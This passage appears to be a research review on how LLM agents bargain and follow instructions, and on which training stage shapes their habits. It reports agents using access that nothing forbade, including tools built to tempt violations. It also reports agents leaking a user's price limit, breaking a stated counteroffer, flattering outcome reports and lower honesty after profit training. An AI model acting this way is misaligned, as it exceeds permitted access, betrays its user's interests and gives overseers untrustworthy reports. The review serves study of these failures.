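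In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user omits part of the instructions. They wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions or compiling a report, then made other versions in which the goal, the background information or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models ran each version in four harnesses (the software through which a model uses tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

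| Instructions | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Background missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

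An unclear goal usually stops the work, so the user notices. When the constraints were unclear, the agents still finished about as many tasks as before, but compliance fell by an average of 73 points. A user who looked only at the finished work would not notice this drop.

Huang and colleagues judged the agents that scored 4.7% by constraints that the prompt no longer contained, so those agents weren't disobeying instructions. Their score reflects a default tendency to use whatever access they have unless something forbids it. The environments also included tools designed to tempt agents into violations, so ordinary tasks would probably produce fewer violations.

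Agents seldom asked about the gap. Across the six incomplete versions, they requested clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every question had received a full answer, by replacing each run that included a question with the same system's average on the complete version:

estimated score = (1 − C) × observed score + C × score with complete instructions

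When goals were missing, the share of runs that did everything right rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When constraints were unclear, average compliance rose only from about 26% to 30%, because so few of the agents that would break a rule had asked about it. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state first what an agent may do and access, and then the result they want.

When instructions give a bargaining limit but don't say to keep it secret, they leave out a constraint of this kind. If the agent states the limit, the counterparty gains information and the talks continue, so neither the agent nor the user gets a signal that anything went wrong. This fits Liu's finding that open-weight models often stated a limit when the prompt didn't call it confidential. The comparison is only an analogy, though, because none of these computer tasks involved a counterparty.

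Confidentiality is still harder to secure with a rule than a price limit is. An agent can check a price against $750 once, before accepting, but it has to check every sentence it writes for disclosure, including those meant to sound firm. A phrase such as "limits or bottom line" also covers many different sentences, which may be why Liu's checklist, which used those words, did so little to reduce breaches.

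### Adjectives, worked examples and internal steering

An instruction to act in a certain manner can leave the degree up to the model. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) found that small changes in wording may take the model from no change in behaviour to an extreme one. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a choice between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning a prize that varied in size. Without special instructions, it gambled once the prize reached about 125 tokens. Calling the agent "barely risky" changed nothing, but calling it "slightly risky" made it gamble for a prize of 20 to 25 tokens, less than the 50 it could have had for certain.

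They also had the model respond to ultimatum offers out of 100 tokens and compared prompts with steering, which changes the numbers inside the model while it is working. One form of steering uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on those internal numbers to tell accepted offers from rejected ones. The probe finds a direction, ŵ, along which the two differ, and the researchers then shift the model's internal state, h, along it:

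steered state = h + λ × ŵ

A positive λ pushes the model towards acceptance and a negative one towards rejection, with a stronger effect the further λ is from zero. The other form of steering uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into thousands of features with readable descriptions. Researchers can then amplify a feature connected with altruism.

| Method | Prize at which the agent starts to gamble | Offer at which the agent starts to accept |
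|---|---|---|
| No intervention | About 125 | About 30 |
| Risk-taking or altruistic persona | About 20 | 10 |
| Six worked examples with reasoning | 97 to 101 | About 10 to 40 |
| Steering with a probe | About 30 to 200 | Targets from 30 to 60 |

The range for worked examples comes from varying how many of the six examples showed the action in question. In the lottery, varying this number hardly changed the model's behaviour, while the probe could set the switching point to within about 2 tokens of a chosen target. In the ultimatum game, worked examples shifted the acceptance threshold gradually, which an adjective had not done. Fan and colleagues conclude that steering has a clear advantage for risk and a much smaller one for altruism.

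"Altruism" is a doubtful name for what the researchers changed. They labelled every accepted offer as high in altruism, but a selfish responder also accepts low offers, because a few tokens are better than none. The probe may therefore have detected willingness to agree rather than altruism. That is arguably more useful for bargaining, since it shows that a user can adjust this model's lowest acceptable offer with examples in plain text. However, a responder facing a single offer can't make a counteroffer, and users of commercial agents usually can't access the model's internal state.

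### Disobedience and inability

An agent that does badly after receiving an instruction may not have followed it, or may have tried to follow it and failed. It matters which happened, because clearer wording can fix only the first problem.

If a change of wording alone produces a behaviour, the model was already capable of it. GPT-4o stopped cooperating with defectors when Lu and colleagues shortened its prompt, so it could already recognise the losses from defection when it was cooperating. Deng and colleagues' agents stopped treating their limits as negotiable after repeated reminders, so they too had already been able to compare a price with a limit.

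Some instructions take no skill to follow, so breaking them is disobedience. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that promised to counter with $42 and then accepted $43, even though countering only required it to send a number.

Pochampally gave three models the correct decision and checked only whether they carried it out, which they did in 99.4% to 100% of cases. Their difficulties with ambiguous requests therefore arose in deciding what the user wanted. In a further experiment, however, all ten models asked the user less often when doing tasks with tools than when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission 47.5% of the time when judging, but ended by asking the user in only 4.2% of cases when it had to do the same tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, and nothing in the tool setting mentioned permission, so the model may not have considered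 whether to ask for it. A negotiating agent could similarly give sound advice against accepting a first offer and then accept one.

In Microsoft's marketplace, GPT-4.1's behaviour looks more like a failure to follow guidance than a lack of skill. It was diligent in most scheduling tasks, so it had at least some of the necessary skills. But when buying, it neither gathered information nor pushed back, and instructions to do both barely changed this. The other three models did most of what a competent advocate would do and still paid close to the maximum, which suggests weak tactics or a stubborn seller.

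An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by giving the buyer an exact procedure: open at a quarter of the asking price, raise the bid by no more than a stated amount each round, and leave if the price is still too high in round ten. A buyer that departed from this procedure would be disobeying its instructions. If it complied and paid less than the earlier agents, they had lacked a good plan. If it complied and still got no better price, the seller was preventing a lower one.

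## Which behaviours come from pretraining and which from later training

A developer who wants an agent to bargain differently can change its training as well as its instructions, but what to change in training depends on which stage produced the behaviour. For example, models might concede early because they imitate the haggling in their pretraining text, in which case the developer should change that text, or because human raters preferred agreeable answers, in which case the developer should change the ratings.

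### Two explanations and what they predict

The pretraining explanation is that models imitate the fairness norms and compromises in human writing. The assistant-training explanation is that they bring to negotiations the habits developers reward, which include being agreeable, being open and finishing tasks. An agent with those habits would soften its position when the counterparty objects, reveal its user's budget when asked, accept a poor deal to complete the job and describe the outcome as a success.

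In the ultimatum game, people proposed an equal split about half the time, GPT-4o 96% of the time, and o3-mini 2% of the time. People bargain in many ways, so a model that imitated them should produce a similar mix of proposals. OpenAI made both models and probably trained them on much the same human text, so the difference between them more likely comes from later training than from pretraining.

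The two explanations can be tested in three ways, but only two of the tests separate them.

| Test | If pretraining produced the behaviour | If assistant training produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Put a base model in a negotiation | The behaviour is already common | The behaviour is rare |
| Compare successive versions of one model | Little changes between versions | The behaviour appears or grows once assistant training begins |
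| Retrain the finished model on bargaining rewards | The behaviour fades if the reward penalises it | The behaviour fades if the reward penalises it |

Both stages can also contribute to the same behaviour. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, cite a standard result about preference training that penalises a model for straying from its starting point. The best the model can do under such training is:

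new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model initially proposes an equal split 51% of the time, as people did, and raters favour that answer over the alternatives by 3.14 times β. The odds of an equal split then rise by a factor of exp(3.14), or about 23, which raises the rate to 96%. The same reward would raise a behaviour that started at 1% to only 19%. These numbers are illustrative because the base model behind GPT-4o isn't public, but pretraining could supply a habit in this way and assistant training could make it nearly universal.

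### Cooperation at three stages of training

*Coopshift* comes closest to the test of successive versions. It tests three released versions from each of seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and a version after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last two or the last 40. Every version received the same rules, a stated 99% chance of another round and the goal of earning points over the long run.

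The rates below come from games with 40 rounds visible and are averages over four payoff levels.

| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to a shared pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common resource | Take less of it | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | Pay so that others gain | 54% | 14% | 10% |
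| Volunteer | Bear a cost that benefits everyone | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Threshold project | Join, at the risk of getting nothing | 87% | 76% | 78% |

These declines are evidence against the idea that assistant training makes models accommodating in general. Most of the decline came during supervised fine-tuning, including 40 of the 44 points lost in the donation game. Preference training, which people usually blame for agreeableness, had a much smaller effect.

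In the traveller's dilemma, by contrast, assistant training made the models more cooperative. In this game, two players each claim an amount, and whoever claims less gets a bonus while the other pays a penalty. High claims are better for the pair, but a player can gain by undercutting the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, base models claimed about 40 on average, compared with 67 after supervised fine-tuning and 62 after the later stage.

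The base models' 54% donation rate in the donation game may not reflect an inclination to cooperate. A model choosing at random would donate half the time, and the base models' rate stayed between 53% and 54% whether the other players received 2.4 times what the donor gave up or only 1.1 times. In other games, their choices did vary with the situation. For example, they volunteered 81% of the time when volunteering meant giving up little and 70% when it meant giving up a lot. The lower donation rate after fine-tuning could therefore mean that the fine-tuned models had developed a consistent choice where the base models had none, rather than that they had lost a cooperative habit.

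The fine-tuned versions cooperated less than the base models, but not because they were better at pursuing the stated goal. They earned fewer points than the base models in the public goods and donation games, where contributions always add to the group's total.

Fine-tuned models also reacted more to earlier rounds. Showing models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered average cooperation by about 1 point for base models, 8 after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after the later stage. *Coopshift* suggests a possible spiral, in which one player stops cooperating after a partner defects and the partner responds in kind. A negotiator with that tendency would become stubborn when its partner was stubborn, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training makes models ready to give way.

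In one-shot public goods games, model versions with preference or reward training cooperated 8.6 points more than those with supervised fine-tuning alone. In repeated play they cooperated 0.8 points less, although results varied widely between model families. A developer who checked only one-shot choices might conclude that preference training had made the models generous.

*Coopshift* also followed one family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages. Cooperation rose again when developers trained the model to follow instructions after its preference training. Evidently, different steps of assistant training can raise or lower cooperation.

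### Predicting how people bargain

A brief search found no comparison of the offers that base models and assistants themselves make in the ultimatum or dictator game. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* attributes GPT-4o's ultimatum play to training on human feedback, because the play hardly changed when another model reworded the prompts for greedy proposers. But a habit learned in pretraining should also persist when prompts are reworded, so this result can't show which stage produced the behaviour.

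The nearest comparison for bargaining over several rounds is by Shapira and colleagues, who measured how well models predict people rather than how the models themselves bargain. They compared 120 base models with assistants from the same developer on 10,050 human decisions. In one set of games, two players divided money as in Rubinstein's model. In another, a buyer and a seller exchanged prices and could leave to deal with an outside trader. The people were playing against language models but didn't know it.

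At each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave a model the rules and the conversation so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to "accept" and to the other options. They scored each model by the correlation between these probabilities and what people did. Base models scored higher in 75 of 79 valid comparisons in the division game and 25 of 26 in the price negotiation.

Assistant-trained models predicted people better than base models in the first round of the division game, winning 61 comparisons to 32, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. They also won 57 to 14 on one-shot games with two options per player. Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training helps a model predict people when they behave as a norm prescribes, and hurts once reciprocity and retaliation dominate. If the training had simply damaged the models' knowledge, they should have done worse in all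 of these cases.

These results can't show whether assistants are too ready to agree, because adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change a correlation. Suppose a base model gives three offers a 20%, 40% and 60% chance of acceptance, while an assistant gives them 50%, 70% and 90%. The assistant's predictions are all 30 points higher, but both sets have the same correlation with what people do. Comparing the average predicted acceptance with the actual rate would reveal such a bias, and the same data should allow it.

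The word "normative" also covers two standards. Shapira and colleagues argue that human raters approve of cooperative and fair answers, but in the one-shot games they measured closeness to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. Assistants' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to defect. So at least in those games, assistant training moved predictions towards the equilibrium, which is often the selfish choice. That fits the lower cooperation in *Coopshift* and the play of o3-mini better than it fits a general turn towards kindness.

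*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss of human-likeness across psychology. Its dataset contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. Base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families almost always predicted these responses better than versions with later training. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason.

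One possible explanation is that assistants give more uniform answers and so miss the noise in human behaviour. Binz and colleagues checked this by looking at accuracy, which counts only whether a model's top choice matches the person's. Accuracy fell, which greater uniformity alone would not have caused, so the assistants' preferred answers must have changed as well.

If assistant training moves models away from human behaviour, imitation of people is a poor explanation for defaults that are much more uniform than people's, like GPT-4o's equal splits. Imitation could still explain weaker tendencies, such as a pull towards the counterparty's opening price. Earlier research conflicts on how later training affects biases of this kind. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding that instruction training introduced biases absent from base models, while Binz and colleagues cite several findings that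 human-like biases fade with more post-training.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in experiments. The fine-tuning improved its predictions of human behaviour on tasks that were new to it by 0.28 standard deviations. Later training can therefore make a model either more or less human-like, depending on what the training targets.

### Model families that move in opposite directions

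*Coopshift* and the prediction studies mostly report averages, which can hide changes in opposite directions. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) compared base models with their instruction-trained versions on conflicts between a local custom and a personal preference. In one scenario, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but custom is to wait for the host. The model chooses whether the custom or the preference should prevail.

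Instruction training made Llama much more willing to allow the person's preference, and Qwen slightly more willing. It moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the custom, Mistral the most. Borah and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen respect and propriety in some models and concern for individual choice in others. If training had simply made the models more eager to please the person whose wishes the prompt describes, all four would have moved the same way.

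A negotiating agent faces a related conflict when its user wants more than most people would call a fair price. The experiment gives no reason to expect assistant training to settle that conflict the same way in every model. Its scenarios differ from a real negotiation, though, because the guest is a character rather than the model's user and nobody bargains over money.

Older assistants already differed in their priorities. In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) gave six of them 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to admit to disliking a meal that a friend has cooked. GPT-4-turbo tended to choose the truthful action and Mixtral-8x7B tended to sacrifice it, each by a margin of just over 9%. On a handful of dilemmas that set privacy against values such as transparency, GPT-4-turbo leaned away from privacy, although OpenAI's published principles included protecting people's privacy.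 A negotiating agent with the same tendency could reveal its user's limit, but a handful of dilemmas about other matters is weak evidence for this.

### Why base models are hard to test

A base model may respond to a request to negotiate by writing another request or an essay on negotiation. Shapira and colleagues got usable predictions only by ending the prompt with an unfinished line of machine-readable text, missing only the one-word decision. With looser endings, the probability that base models assigned to any valid decision fell from about 90% to below 10%. With an ordinary negotiation prompt, a base model might therefore make few concessions simply because it makes few offers.

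Format is a second problem. Assistants are trained with special markers around each speaker's turn, which base models mostly haven't learned. Giving each model its usual format means that the two receive different prompts, but giving both the same format puts one at a disadvantage. Shapira and colleagues tried all three options. Base models won by about 10 to 1 when each model had its usual format, by 5 to 1 when both had plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both had the assistant's markers, so using different formats widened the gap but didn't create it.

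Discarding failed answers also introduces a bias. Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair of models if either gave too little probability to valid decisions, or if both predicted people poorly. This left 26 of the 120 pairs in the price negotiation. Base models that handle a structured negotiation well may not be typical.

Pretraining and later training have also become harder to separate. Web text collected since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 contains many conversations with assistants, and some developers add instruction-style examples near the end of pretraining. A recent base model may therefore have learned how assistants bargain before anyone trains it as an assistant. If it concedes early, the source could be human haggling or the behaviour of older assistants.

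Binz and colleagues found that the gap in human-likeness between base models and assistants in the Qwen family grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Any assistant text in the base models' training data might be expected to narrow this gap, but it didn't stop them from becoming better at predicting people. The widening gap doesn't rule out contamination in a narrow area like bargaining. A cleaner test would use base models whose training text ends before November 2022.

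### Retraining models to bargain

Several research teams have trained finished models further on negotiations. Hua and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter model in six settings, including second-hand sales, job offers and meeting times. After the training, 78% of its opening bids as a buyer were below its target price, up from 3% before. A single model that combined what it had learned in all six settings scored an average of 0.627, about the same as the much larger GPT-4.1 (0.625) and GPT-5.2 (0.613).

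Hua and colleagues attribute the earlier behaviour to the habits of an assistant. But when a buyer opens at its target, the cause may be a literal reading of the instruction, with the target taken as the price to ask for, rather than a tendency to please. The same may be true of the buyers in Shah and colleagues' house sale.

Much of what the training added looks like skill at particular kinds of negotiation. If the problem were one general eagerness to agree, reducing it in one setting should have helped in all of them. With one exception, improvements carried over mainly between games with similar structures, and training on games unlike the rest didn't improve results in the others. The exception was training on one broad negotiation over several issues, which improved nearly every other setting, as a general eagerness to agree would predict. Hua and colleagues also improved results by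 teaching the model to infer what the other side wanted, act, and predict the reply, and models that predicted the next move better got better outcomes.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* gives nearly the opposite diagnosis. It attributes bad deals to pretraining objectives, which it says reward fluency and agreeableness. Pretraining as usually defined rewards correct predictions of the next word, whether the speaker is agreeable or rude, so the paper may mean all the training before a model is taught to negotiate. Neither diagnosis was tested on a base model.

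For the paper, the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two steps. They first fine-tuned them on negotiations that models had produced by playing against themselves. This roughly doubled the share of the surplus that the models captured when they made a deal, but they made fewer deals. Doubling the share raises a user's average gain only if the number of deals falls by less than half. The researchers then used reinforcement learning against a fixed, stronger opponent. The deal rate recovered, but the models lost some of the surplus they had gained.

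The paper attributes this reversal to the reward, which didn't distinguish a sensible decision to walk away from a foolish acceptance. A model trained with such a reward learns to close deals. This is direct evidence that rewarding completed deals can make an agent settle for less, which the assistant-training explanation depends on. It doesn't establish that the same thing happened in commercial assistants, whose developers reward many other kinds of finished tasks.

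Assistant training doesn't impose one style of bargaining. In the same paper, five leading commercial models played 15,000 negotiations against one another. The most successful model opened far from its limit and then conceded enough to close, which earned it the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. A more accommodating model got the smallest share as a buyer and closed the fewest purchases.

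For secrecy, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, rewarded models for getting the user's task done without giving away facts that a counterparty could exploit. After each reply, a second model that had never seen the user's private information tried to reconstruct it. A judge then scored how much the second model had recovered, weighting serious facts more heavily:

leakage = sum of (severity × amount recovered) / sum of severities

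reward = usefulness − 0.5 × leakage

Suppose the user's maximum price has a severity of 3 and two minor facts have a severity of 1 each. A reply that reveals only the maximum has a leakage of 3/5, or 0.6. If it is otherwise fully useful, its reward is 0.7. A fully useful reply that reveals nothing gets a reward of 1, and a refusal that achieves nothing gets 0, even though it keeps every secret. The reward therefore doesn't encourage a model to protect its user by refusing to help.

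The training cut leakage per reply by 31 to 44 percentage points in two models with 8 billion parameters. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, started at 37%, so the training removed most of its leakage. Usefulness rose by as much as 11 points. A reward that counts both leaks and refusals can evidently reduce one without increasing the other, which no method Li and Shi tried had done. These figures come from single replies, and a counterparty that presses for several rounds may extract more.

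Huang and colleagues argue that the usual goals of assistant training (helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty) do not specify how to protect a user's bargaining position. On this account, models leak because no stage of training taught them discretion, rather than because assistant training taught them to leak. A candid reply to a seller's question about the user's budget is helpful and honest by ordinary standards, but it harms only the user.

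### What retraining leaves open

Removing a behaviour through training does not show which stage of training produced it. Suppose a model acting as a buyer concedes too fast. It may have copied hasty buyers from web text, raters may have rewarded it for being pleasant, or it may never have learned how far a seller can lower the price. A reward for lower prices would make the buyer concede more slowly in all three cases, so the improvement does not favour any one explanation.

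Retraining does show that a particular reward is enough to change a behaviour. When *Used Car Salesbots?* trained a model for profit, the model's honesty score fell, so later training can add a tendency as well as remove one. Anthropic suspects that helpfulness training made its shopkeeper too generous. Like the diagnosis by Hua and colleagues, this is a reasonable conjecture about a finished model, made without a base model or an alternative training run for comparison.

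Researchers could run a better test with existing models, because several of the families in *Coopshift*, including OLMo-3, have a public version from each training stage. An experimenter could give every version the same unfinished negotiation transcript, ending just before the seller's next price, and have it fill in the number. Repeating this at different points in the conversation would show how far each version concedes and whether it settles halfway between the last two offers. A transcript in which the buyer asks for the seller's minimum price would test whether each version discloses it. Changing the speaker's label from "seller" to "seller's assistant" would show whether the assistant role alone makes a difference.

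To establish why a model concedes, a developer would have to train the same base model twice, once with all the examples and ratings and once without those that favour agreeable answers. If the second model conceded less, the omitted data would be the cause. If both conceded equally, the habit would have come from pretraining or from something else the two training runs shared.

Nobody has yet shown that negotiating agents produce flattering reports. Assistant training is known to be one way that sycophancy in general can arise, because people rate flattering answers more highly. A base model hasn't been trained on such ratings, though its pretraining data contains plenty of human flattery.

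| Tendency | Evidence for pretraining | Evidence for assistant training | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair offers | Fairness norms and accounts of the classic games are common in text | GPT-4o and o3-mini make opposite offers; cooperation mostly falls after the base stage in *Coopshift* | Moderate that later training changes how fairly models play, in either direction; weak on where equal offers began |
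| Early concession | Only the presence of hasty bargainers in text | A reward that favoured closing deals reduced surplus shares; Hua and colleagues reversed timid openings by retraining | Moderate that such rewards can cause it; weak that they did so in commercial assistants |
| Splitting the difference | "Meet in the middle" is a stock phrase of human haggling | None specific to this habit | Weak; the case for pretraining is plausible but untested |
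| Revealing the user's limit | None | The usual training goals omit bargaining secrecy, and Huang and colleagues reduced leaks by rewarding it | Weak; missing training in discretion fits as well as a trained habit of openness |
| Flattering reports | Only the presence of flattery in text | People rate flattering answers more highly | Moderate for sycophancy in general; weak for negotiation reports |
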